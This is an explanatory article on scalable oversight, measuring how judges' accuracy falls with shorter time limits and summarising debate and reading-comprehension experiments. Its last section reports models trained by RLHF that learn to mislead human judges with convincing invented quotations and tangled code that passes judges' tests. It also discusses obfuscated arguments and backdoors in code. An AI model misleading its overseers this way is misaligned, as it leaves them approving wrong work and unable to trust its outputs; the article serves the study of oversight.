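# Varying judges' time limits to measure how oversight weakens as AI pulls ahead

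## Time limits and ability gaps: the basic measures

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. The problem arises because human raters approve or reject a model's outputs during training, which pushes the model toward whatever the raters approve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, starts from the worry that people may struggle to judge AI actions efficiently once AI systems match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly says that AI progress raises the difficulty of the tasks AI can do but not of the tasks people can reliably evaluate.

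Researchers want to know how quickly judges' mistakes increase as the AI pulls ahead. A direct test would have people judge systems far beyond human ability in every respect, which nobody can do yet. The test would also need an answer key, and it is unclear who could write one outside fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

Experimenters therefore weaken the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, another FAR.AI talk, describes the usual design, known as sandwiching. A non-expert supervises an AI using an oversight procedure, and the experimenter checks whether the result meets an expert's standard. A common stand-in for expertise is access to a text. The expert has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the non-expert has to answer questions about it without seeing it. This kind of handicap is hard to grade because expertise has no obvious unit. A time limit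 is easier to grade because it can be measured in minutes and set to any length.

The judge, or overseer, is the person or AI model that decides whether another system's output is correct or acceptable, and the overseen model is the system that produced the output. The gap is how far the overseen model exceeds the judge in ability, knowledge or the effort available for the task. A time budget is the time the experimenter allows the judge for one decision. A time curve plots a judge's accuracy against the time budget, with everything else fixed. Its lowest sensible value is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% when there are two options. Its highest value is the judge's ceiling, the accuracy the judge approaches as time becomes unlimited. A ceiling can be well below 100%, because some judges would get some questions wrong however long they looked.

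### Time allowed and time used

A time budget is an experimental treatment. The experimenter assigns it, ideally at random, so that judges with one minute and judges with ten minutes face similar questions and differ on average only in their time limit. If the ten-minute judges do better, the extra time explains it. The time a judge actually uses is an outcome. It depends on how hard the question is, how careful the judge is and how soon the judge feels sure, all of which also affect accuracy.

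Research on school and skills tests shows that time used can be a misleading measure. In the international reading data behind *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated*, students spent longer on harder tasks, and better readers spent longer than weaker ones. Difficulty and skill therefore have opposite effects on the relation between time and success. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* summarises studies in which people who worked faster did better, worse or no differently. Faster work went with lower success in problem solving but higher success in reading. These findings don't show how the same people would do if given another five minutes.

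Accuracy can vary differently with time allowed than with time used, as Heitz (2014) shows with simulated data in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of the psychological literature. In the simulation, average accuracy rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadline lengthens from 225 to 325 to 425 milliseconds. But among responses collected under any one deadline, accuracy can rise with time used, stay flat or fall, depending only on whether wrong answers tend to come faster or slower than right ones. An oversight experiment that grouped judges by the minutes they took could therefore find that accuracy falls with time, even if every judge would have been more accurate with a longer limit. It is safer to compare judges by the time limit they were given and to include those who finished early.

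Judges who know their time limit can plan for it, skimming when they have one minute and reading closely when they have ten. Psychologists can prevent such planning by cutting the decision short with an unpredictable signal. Heitz cites one study that tested the same people with both methods and found surprisingly similar results, though people performed somewhat worse under the signal.

### The speed-accuracy function

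The standard equation for the effect of time on accuracy goes back to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren in 1977. Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, write it as follows for a choice between two options, where t is time:

accuracy = 0.5 + λ(1 − e^(−γ(t − δ))) if t is greater than δ

accuracy = 0.5 if t is δ or less

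The parameter δ is the minimum time, before which the person can only guess. For a judge of AI output, it would include at least the time needed to read the question and the candidate answers. λ is the most the person can improve over guessing, so the accuracy ceiling is 0.5 + λ, and λ cannot exceed 0.5. γ is the rate at which accuracy approaches that ceiling. At time δ + 1/γ, the person has made about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the possible improvement.

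A hypothetical judge might have a minimum time (δ) of 30 seconds, an accuracy ceiling of 85% (so λ = 0.35) and a rate of 1/60 per second. With a time limit of 90 seconds, t − δ is 60 seconds and the exponent is −1, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.632, or 72%. Accuracy rises to 80% at 150 seconds and 83% at 210 seconds. The first minute after the minimum time therefore adds 22 percentage points, the second adds 8 and the third adds 3. Because the approach to the ceiling is exponential, each minute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, about 63%.

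Many psychologists plot d′ ("d-prime") instead of the percentage correct. d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, separately from any general leaning toward one answer, and guessing gives a value of zero. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* uses d′ when it gives Wickelgren's equation. Separating ability from leaning would matter for oversight because a judge who approves nearly everything can score well on percentage correct when most of the outputs are fine.

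Oversight research borrows this equation from experiments on much quicker and simpler tasks, such as recognising a word from a list. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* (Franck and Wagers, 2020) gives the typical range of such experiments as about 100 to 3,000 milliseconds. Judging a legal contract or a piece of software takes minutes or days, and involves looking things up, changing one's mind and getting tired. Applying the equation there assumes that the same shape holds, which needs its own evidence. The equation also cannot represent a judge who gets worse with time, such as one whom a persuasive model gradually talks into a wrong answer.

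Another practical obstacle is the number of trials needed. Baek and Park say the conventional approach requires six to eight time settings with about 100 trials each. That takes little time when a trial lasts a second, but at an average of five minutes per decision, 600 to 800 trials would take one judge 50 to 67 hours. Baek and Park's own method picks the most informative time setting as the experiment proceeds, and in simulations it used 50 to 150 trials for a single curve. Heitz writes that three deadlines are enough to describe the curve mathematically and that five to eight are not uncommon, but warns that very short deadlines produce guessing and very long ones have little or no effect.

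### Moving along a curve and changing the curve

A shorter time limit gives an earlier point on the same curve, because the judge's minimum time, rate and ceiling stay the same. A difference in ability may change the curve itself. The table compares the judge from the example with two other invented judges, one who works at half the rate and one who works at the same rate but has a ceiling of 65%.

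| Time budget | Judge from the example | Slow judge | Judge with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| 90 seconds | 72% | 64% | 59% |
| 150 seconds | 80% | 72% | 63% |
| 270 seconds | 84% | 80% | 65% |
| 600 seconds | 85% | 85% | 65% |

At 60 seconds the slow judge and the judge with a low ceiling are two points apart, too close for a small experiment to separate them. At ten minutes they are 20 points apart. Cutting the example judge's time reproduces the slow judge exactly. The example judge is as accurate after 90 seconds as the slow judge is after 150, and a similar match exists at every longer time limit. No such match exists for the judge with a low ceiling. Holding the example judge to 64 seconds lowers its accuracy to 65%, but another minute would raise it to 78%, while no amount of extra time would help the judge with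 a low ceiling. Short time limits therefore imitate a capability gap well to the extent that the gap slows judges down, but they overstate the benefit of more time to the extent that the gap lowers judges' ceiling.

Psychologists have observed both slower rates and lower ceilings. Heitz reports an experiment with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds, in which participants had to name the middle letter of a row while the letters around it pointed to the wrong response. The accuracy of people with high and low working memory capacity began to rise above chance at about the same time and appeared to reach the same ceiling, differing only in rate. In several studies alcohol also lowered the rate, more so at higher doses. Franck and Wagers, by contrast, describe studies of sentence reading in which a greater distance between a verb and its object lowered readers' ceiling but didn't change their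 speed. Those studies varied the sentences rather than the readers, so a lower ceiling can come from a harder task as well as from a weaker judge.

*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) offers a mechanism that fits this distinction. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a required amount, then answers. Instructions to hurry or be careful change how much evidence the person requires, while the difficulty of the material changes the quality of the evidence. Time pressure on a judge resembles the instruction to hurry, and overseeing a more capable AI resembles working with harder material, because the AI's errors are harder to see.

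The best judges in a two-minute experiment may not be the best judges for a two-day audit. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* cites findings that ability under a time limit correlates only moderately with ability without one, and that scores under deadlines reflect how many problems a person solves per unit of time.

### Elo ratings

The other way to measure a gap leaves time out and compares results. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which players gain or lose points according to whom they beat, and AI researchers now use it to rank models. If an opponent's rating is D points above a player's, the player's probability of winning is

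P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

When D = 0, P is 1/2, or 50%. When D = 200, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so P is 1/4.16, or 24%. When D = 400, the power is 10, so P is 1/11, or 9%. (In chess, P is an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win.) P depends only on the difference between the ratings, and equal increases in that difference multiply the odds by equal factors. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one.

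That multiplication is a strong assumption about the players. If one player beats another at ten to one, and the loser beats a third at ten to one, the formula gives the first player odds of a hundred to one against the third, whether or not the two have ever met. The rule would fail if some players' styles happened to suit or frustrate others'. A rating also doesn't show why one side wins. Two judges may trail a model by the same 200 points, one for lack of speed and the other for lack of knowledge, and their time curves would be very different.

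An Elo-gap curve plots the probability that oversight succeeds against the difference in Elo rating between the judge and the model being overseen. The chess formula cannot be used directly for this curve because it has the weaker player's chance of winning approach zero as the gap grows, while a judge who guesses at random between two answers is still right half the time. A model's general rating also may not match its skill at deceiving a judge or detecting deception, so researchers have fitted separate ratings for oversight tasks.

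### Oversight as a question of cost

The argument for using time as a measure comes from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He observes that discussions of oversight usually picture an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand. He accepts that oversight methods should help there, but he thinks another situation is more central: people would eventually understand any particular action if they investigated it for long enough, but AI systems take too many actions for people to do this for all of them. On this view, oversight methods are meant to achieve a given quality of judgement with less human time.

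A reply under the post gives the example of an AI told to fix a bug. The AI writes some code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer then has to rate the work and find out whether it does harm, such as by adding a security hole. For one change, the reviewer could feasibly go through everything the AI did.

A hypothetical company with 100 reviewers who each work eight hours has 48,000 minutes of review a day. If its AI systems submit 10,000 changes a day, each change gets 4.8 minutes, and reviewers like the example judge above would be right about 84% of the time. If the systems submit ten times as many changes, each gets about 29 seconds. That is less than the judge's minimum time, so accuracy drops to chance, even though the reviewers and the difficulty of the changes are the same. The company would do better to review a tenth of the changes for 4.8 minutes each and leave the rest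 unread.

Shlegeris would therefore like to see work on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, especially in auditing code for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone in later. Time curves would show how that quality changes with judges' time. He also asks whether developers might do better to train advanced models on far fewer but far more expensive human judgements than they now collect, which would allow more time for each. He says oversight can fall short in two ways. A project may be unable to produce enough judgements of the required quality, or the judgements may arrive too late, while AI agents wait for approval.

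He concedes that some actions are so subtle that overseeing a single one would cost more than the AI project's entire budget, and that for those it makes no difference whether people could understand the action in principle. He sets such cases aside because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape an investigation on which the project spent its whole budget. The post gives no measurements to support this forecast, and the argument that cost is the main difficulty weakens as the gap between AI and human ability widens.

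Geoffrey Irving was one of the researchers who in 2018 proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In a comment under the post, he endorsed the quantitative story and linked to two pieces of work. He described one as the "purest quantitative situation for debate" and cited the other for what happens when non-quantitative aspects come back in.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about an idealised case in which a computation can consult human judgement one question at a time. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of its reasoning, including its predictions of what a human would say at each point. The opposing AI points to a single step that it alleges is wrong, and the human checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however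 long the reasoning is. The result holds only for reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time, which is also Shlegeris's central situation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge must read. For a calculation that a circuit of s logic gates can perform, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

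*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) raises difficulties that go beyond the resources debate requires. An AI may have learned shortcuts that let it answer in a few steps a question that would take an enormous number of steps to answer in a form people can check. The natural remedy is to let the AI use its shortcuts and break down only the disputed step, but this fails when an AI splits a problem into many parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater then has to check every part. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) still lists it among the limitations of debate, and adds that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

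The time curve for an obfuscated argument would also differ in shape from Wickelgren's. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge can check one step a minute with no hint where to look. The chance of having found the flaw is 5% after 50 minutes and 50% after 500. Each minute adds the same amount to that chance, so a judge with any ordinary time limit will almost always miss the error.

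## Reading-comprehension judges given 45 seconds to 5 minutes

The closest thing to a measured time curve comes from people answering questions about short stories that they have too little time to read. Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that reading time stands in for expertise in these experiments, most of which his group at New York University ran. A text of about 5,000 words takes around 20 minutes to read, so judges who get only a minute or two have the information they need but can't read all of it.

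### QuALITY's timed and untimed readers

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), the set of texts and questions that these experiments share. The texts, mostly science fiction stories, average 5,159 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers.

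Crowd workers then answered the questions under two sets of rules. In the timed version, a worker read the question and answer choices with no time limit, then pressed a button that showed the text for 40 seconds. The worker could skim the text or search it for keywords, and had 5 more seconds to answer after it disappeared. A blank counted as wrong. Five workers answered each question this way. In the untimed version, three or five workers read the whole text carefully and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

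Timed readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time. Time does not account for all of this 43-percentage-point difference, because the procedure favoured questions that hurried readers fail. Writers earned a bonus for each clear question that most timed readers got wrong, and they received feedback between rounds on how to write more of them. Pang and colleagues also dropped questions that untimed readers disagreed on or that most of them found unclear. The untimed readers' votes helped set the official answers, which raises their agreement a little further.

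More of the effect comes from how the questions were divided into hard and easy. A question counts as hard if at least three of its five timed readers got it wrong, as happened with 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Timed accuracy on the hard questions is therefore low by definition, and some of the failures are bad luck. If all the questions were equally difficult and each timed reader had a 48.2% chance of answering any of them correctly, luck alone would classify 53% of them as hard. The original readers would have scored 31% on those questions, while new readers with the same 45 seconds would score 48%, a gain of about 17 points without any extra time. The real division is not all luck, since untimed readers also did worse on the hard questions.

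The figure usually quoted for human accuracy on QuALITY, 93.5%, is the accuracy of a majority vote. Pang and colleagues had three new people answer each of 367 questions without a time limit and scored the majority answer. If three readers were each right 84.5% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right about 93.5% of the time. The figure therefore isn't comparable to a single timed reader's 48.2%. A fairer comparison is with the share of questions that at least three of the five timed readers got right, which was 50.1%.

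Timed accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, even though the time limit stayed the same and the writers were trying to make the readers fail. Pang and colleagues suggest that the readers found better ways to search. This 19-point gain is larger than the effect of any longer limit, up to 5 minutes, in the experiments below.

The untimed readers are also hard to place on the time axis. They spent about three minutes per question, but only because they read the story once for 20 questions. A judge with a single question would still need most of that reading time. The same difficulty arises in overseeing AI whenever several decisions depend on the same document or program.

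### Ninety seconds, with and without arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a minimal form of debate on draft QuALITY questions. They kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Freelancers who had read the whole text wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer and chose up to three short excerpts as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose an answer they had defended and it was right, and 50 cents when it was wrong.

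The judges were 194 crowd workers. They had unlimited time to study the question and the two answers, then 90 seconds with the text and another 30 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Judges rotated through three versions of the task, which showed the text alone, the text with the excerpts, or the text with the excerpts and the arguments. No judge saw the same question twice, and three judges answered each question in each version.

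Parrish and colleagues had picked a wrong answer if most of QuALITY's timed readers had chosen it, if most of its untimed readers had named it the best decoy, or if both were true, as in about half the questions. They report accuracy separately for each case:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Text only | Text and excerpts | Text, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
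| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 judges reported using the arguments, and 21 reported ignoring them because they were too often misleading. The two groups did about equally well.

In the text-only column, judges did best on QuALITY's hard questions when the wrong answer was one that had fooled most 45-second readers but that untimed readers had not singled out. This is surprising because these answers had already misled hurried readers. Parrish and colleagues had expected the opposite and offer no firm explanation. Luck in the original five votes would explain part of the result, because some of those wrong answers would have been less tempting than the votes suggested.

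### Why doubling the limit changed so little

Before the main experiment, a smaller group of 55 judges tried different time limits, and five of them answered each question. In the first round, every question had a 60-second limit. Several judges complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments, so in the second round half the questions had a 90-second limit. In the third round, half the questions had a 90-second limit and half had a 120-second limit.

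Parrish and colleagues describe the outcome in two ways. In the discussion section, they write that the limits made "virtually no difference" and that people tended to be slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In Appendix F, they report that accuracy increased very slightly when the limit went from 60 to 90 seconds, and that the increase with longer limits was clearest for judges who had only the text. Both accounts could be true if accuracy rose a little up to 90 seconds and then dropped, but they don't mention such a drop in the appendix. They present the pilot results as a chart of how many of the five judges got each question right, without a percentage or a statistical test for each limit. The differences were plainly small, but their direction is unclear.

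The result was flat partly because most judges did not use all their time. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, the median judge finished in 69 seconds with only the text, 54 seconds with the excerpts, and 57 seconds with the excerpts and arguments. A longer limit helps only the judges who are still working when the shorter one runs out. If 20% of judges were still reading at 90 seconds, and another 30 seconds made them 10 percentage points more accurate, overall accuracy would rise by 2 points.

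Judges who wanted to maximize their hourly pay had little reason to spend longer on a question. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so a judge who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds per question made $16.40 an hour. At that rate, another 30 seconds is worth about 14 cents, so spending it on the same question would pay off only if it raised the judge's chance of being right by about 34 points, to 99%. An overseer with more at stake might use the same time limit differently.

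The order of the rounds is a weaker explanation. The 60-second judgments came early and the 120-second ones late, when the judges had more practice. Judges in the main experiment improved by about 4 points between their first ten questions and their last ten, so practice should have made the longer limits look better than they were. It cannot by itself explain a flat result, but better deception may have cancelled out its effect. Between rounds, the argument writers saw how their work had fared, and they had a strong incentive to make wrong answers more convincing. If they succeeded, accuracy in later rounds would have fallen for judges who saw the arguments, but not for judges who saw only the text. This would fit the appendix, where the text-only judges gained most from longer limits, though they may have gained most because they had more searching to do. Comparing the two halves of the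 second round, and the two halves of the third, would remove most of the effect of practice, but the chart groups the results by limit, not by round.

Screening the judges may also have hidden some of the effect. Candidates for the pilot had to pass a trial of the timed task, and 11 of the 68 failed. This excluded the people who struggled most under time pressure and who might have gained most from a longer limit.

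The range of time limits was also narrow. Someone who needs 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word story gets through 5% of it in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 70% at 60 seconds to 90% at 20 minutes, going from 60 to 120 seconds would add only about 1 of those 20 points. Parrish and colleagues concede that 120 seconds may still have been too short, so that people rushed as much as they did with 60, although they would then have expected more variation between judges.

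### How many judgments a small rise requires

An experiment can also miss a real rise because it has too few judgments. The standard formula for the number needed at each of two time limits is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies at the two limits. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

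One example is a rise from 71% to 74%, which starts near the accuracy of judges in the main experiment and is slightly smaller than their gain from practice. The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The terms in the square brackets are 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059 and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924, which add up to 0.3983. The squared difference is 0.03², or 0.0009, so this rise would need 7.84 × 0.3983 / 0.0009, or about 3,500, judgments at each limit. A rise of 5 points would need about 1,200 and a rise of 10 points about 280.

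These figures assume that the judgments are independent, but five judges' answers to the same question are correlated because an easy question helps all of them. If that correlation were 0.2, the number of judgments needed per time limit would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 6,200.

The pilot was probably smaller than that. The published dataset has 1,472 questions. If five pilot judges answered each question in each version, and the three rounds were equally large, there were about 2,500 text-only judgments at 90 seconds and 1,200 at 120 seconds. Even if all these judgments were independent, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more. So the pilot is good evidence against a rise of 10 points between one and two minutes, but it could easily have missed a rise of 2 or 3.

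### A limit of five minutes

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and based the time limit on how long judges took in a pilot. The 32 freelance judges in the pilot answered three times: after reading the first arguments or excerpts without a time limit, after reading the second round, and after seeing the text itself for up to 5 minutes. The researchers kept the 16 who did best after seeing the text. These judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first answer, 56 over the second and 117 over the third. Three-quarters of the first answers took 101 seconds or less, and three-quarters of the third took 195 or less. These two times add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers allowed 5 minutes per answer in the main experiment.

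Most judges will seldom reach the time limit this procedure sets. Slow reading is therefore unlikely to spoil the result, which makes the procedure a fair test of arguments. But it reveals little about time pressure, and the main experiment had no other limit for comparison.

All the judges saw the text and the excerpts, and for some questions they also saw the arguments. They could abstain. When the payments encouraged them to answer if they were at least 60% sure, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time and otherwise abstained. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. When the payments rewarded abstaining below 75% certainty, judges abstained much more often and were wrong about 13% of the time, with or without arguments. Excluding abstentions, none of the arguments, the second round or the payments had a significant effect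 on accuracy.

The second round also gave judges another 5 minutes with the text. Under the first payment scheme, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time both before and after this round, even with some additional excerpts. This is only weak evidence that more time would not have helped, because judges may have spent very little of the second 5 minutes reading.

If everyone who abstained had guessed, accuracy with the 5-minute limit would have been about 79%, which is 5 to 7 points above the 72% to 74% that earlier judges reached with excerpts in 90 seconds. The difference between the two groups of judges could account for that whole gap. The earlier judges were crowd workers who had passed a short reading test, while the later ones were the better half of a group of freelancers whom the researchers had hired for their writing and relevant work experience.

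*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a test closer to the one QuALITY's timed readers took. Five people had 5 minutes per question on 100 QuALITY questions, and saw all four answers but no excerpts or arguments. Four of them averaged 48.6%, about the same as QuALITY's readers scored in 45 seconds. The fifth scored 89%. Bowman and colleagues left this person out of their results because the experiment required judges who needed help. They could not rule out cheating, but thought the person was probably an unusually fast reader. Including this person would raise the average to 57%.

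The fast reader may be more informative than the other four. Someone who can read 5,000 words in 5 minutes, or 1,000 words a minute, has in effect read the story, and this person scored about as well as the untimed readers. The other four had more than six times QuALITY's limit but still not enough time to read the text. Questioning a language model that had the whole story did help them, and they averaged 76.8% on a separate set of questions under the same 5-minute limit.

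Judges who can search the text may also have little use for a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suggest that judges in the 90-second experiment paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more by skimming the text. When Michael and colleagues hid the story and removed the time limit, judges of debates between people were right 84% of the time. They warn against comparing that figure with the earlier ones, because both the questions and the judges' access to the text differed. In later work on a different subject, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between AI models. Debate's failure in the timed experiments may therefore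 be due as much to the time-limited task as to debate itself.

### The curve these points support

Only the results from unaided readers can be plotted on the same curve. The last column of the table corrects for guessing by showing how far accuracy moved from the chance level towards 100%.

| Time limit | Source | Answers to choose from | Accuracy | Share of the way from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
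| 45 seconds | Pang and colleagues | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues | 2 | 62.5% to 70.2% | 25% to 40% |
| 5 minutes | Bowman and colleagues | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| None | Pang and colleagues | 4 | 91.2% | 88% |

The rows differ in their judges, pay and choice of questions, so comparisons between them are doubtful. Accuracy appears flat from 45 seconds to 5 minutes, then appears to climb by more than 40 points somewhere between 5 minutes and the time it takes to read the story. The 5-minute row is based on four people and leaves out the one who did well. Only the 60-, 90- and 120-second pilot changed the limit within a single group of judges. These experiments measured accuracy over a short range of time limits, where it was nearly flat, and at one much longer time, so the climb between them is inferred.

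If the flat stretch is real, the usual speed-accuracy function cannot describe the whole curve, because it has accuracy approaching the ceiling at a constant rate. Between 45 seconds and 5 minutes, the four-answer readers closed about 1% of the gap between 48.2% and 91.2%. At that rate they would reach only 51% after half an hour, but people who have read the story score about 90%.

A more likely explanation is that readers answer questions either by searching for keywords or by reading the story. Searching takes under a minute, and spending longer on it soon stops helping. Reading takes 15 to 30 minutes and settles most questions. Judges who only have time to search are therefore roughly as accurate with one minute as with five. The fast reader's score fits this explanation, and so does the benefit of excerpts, which give a hurried judge some of the information they would have gotten from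 reading. Extra time may likewise help overseers of AI only when it lets them use a more thorough method. A reviewer with two minutes for a long program can look for suspicious function names and may do no better with four minutes, but could trace what the program does if given an afternoon.

An experiment could test this by randomly giving the same judges limits between 2 and 30 minutes, on questions that nobody had screened against hurried readers. Because the expected rise is so large, the experiment would not need thousands of judgments at each limit. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 380 judgments per limit, or at most 130 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Judges could answer only one question per story, because they would already know the story when they reached a second question.

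## Judges at a fixed time limit facing a model trained for approval

A judge's accuracy can also change under a fixed time limit if the overseen model changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a fixed time to judge a model's outputs, before and after training the model to win approval.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. If the raters tend to overlook certain mistakes, the reward model probably won't penalize them either, and the first model can raise its score by making those mistakes more often.

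### Three minutes for a question, ten for a program

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each QuALITY question. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. The starting models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters.

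Wen and colleagues ran the training three times, with a different reward each time. The first reading run used a reward model trained on people's untimed verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers. The second used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. The third run was on programming, where there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. People checking programs in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with human verdicts, 0.49.

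The reading judges were 35 freelancers, who had 3 minutes to look at the question, the story and the model's argument. The programming judges were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had 10 minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Each group judged the model's outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. No judge saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues had dropped 10 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students after a trial, for faults such as agreeing blindly with the model, so these judges were probably more careful than typical raters.

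| Task and reward | Judges' error before training | Judges' error after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns give the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges approve, for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Both reading runs began with the same model, so the difference between 41.0% and 46.7% roughly shows how much the choice of questions and judges matters. Judges' overall approval rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first reading run, 9.4 in the second and 14.3 for programs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

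The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. Reading judges used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. Programming judges spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, up from 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading runs and for 90% of the programming judges, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people.

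Both the starting and trained reading models invented quotations, but judges found the trained model's more convincing. The trained model also argued for wrong answers more consistently, whereas the starting model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed them all. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the judge wrote.

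### Worse than guessing

In the first reading run, judges of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers.

Simply trusting the model too much would not produce this result. A judge who approved everything would be wrong exactly as often as the model, which was about half the time. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, put the starting model's accuracy at about 52%, and training hardly changed it. If half the answers are right, then

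error = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of wrong answers approved − share of right answers approved)

An error of 58.5% therefore means that judges approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

With one judgment on each of 250 answers, this figure has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. The margin is probably somewhat wider because Wen and colleagues balanced most of their sample between right and wrong outputs and reweighted the results afterwards. The scoring may also have exaggerated the error rate. Judges could say they were unsure, and the researchers counted this as rejecting the model's answer, so it was scored as an error only when the answer was right. This would raise the error rate if judges were unsure more often about right answers than wrong ones. Judges probably did fall below chance in this run, but perhaps not by much. In the other reading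 run they were close to chance.

Most of the programs were wrong, so a programming judge could beat a coin toss by rejecting them all. When Chandna and colleagues tested a released version of the starting model, it solved 35% of the problems, so rejecting every program unread would have given an error rate of about 35%. The judges' error rate was slightly lower than that before the model was trained for approval, at 31.3%, and considerably higher afterwards, at 45.7%.

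### The same time limit on a different curve

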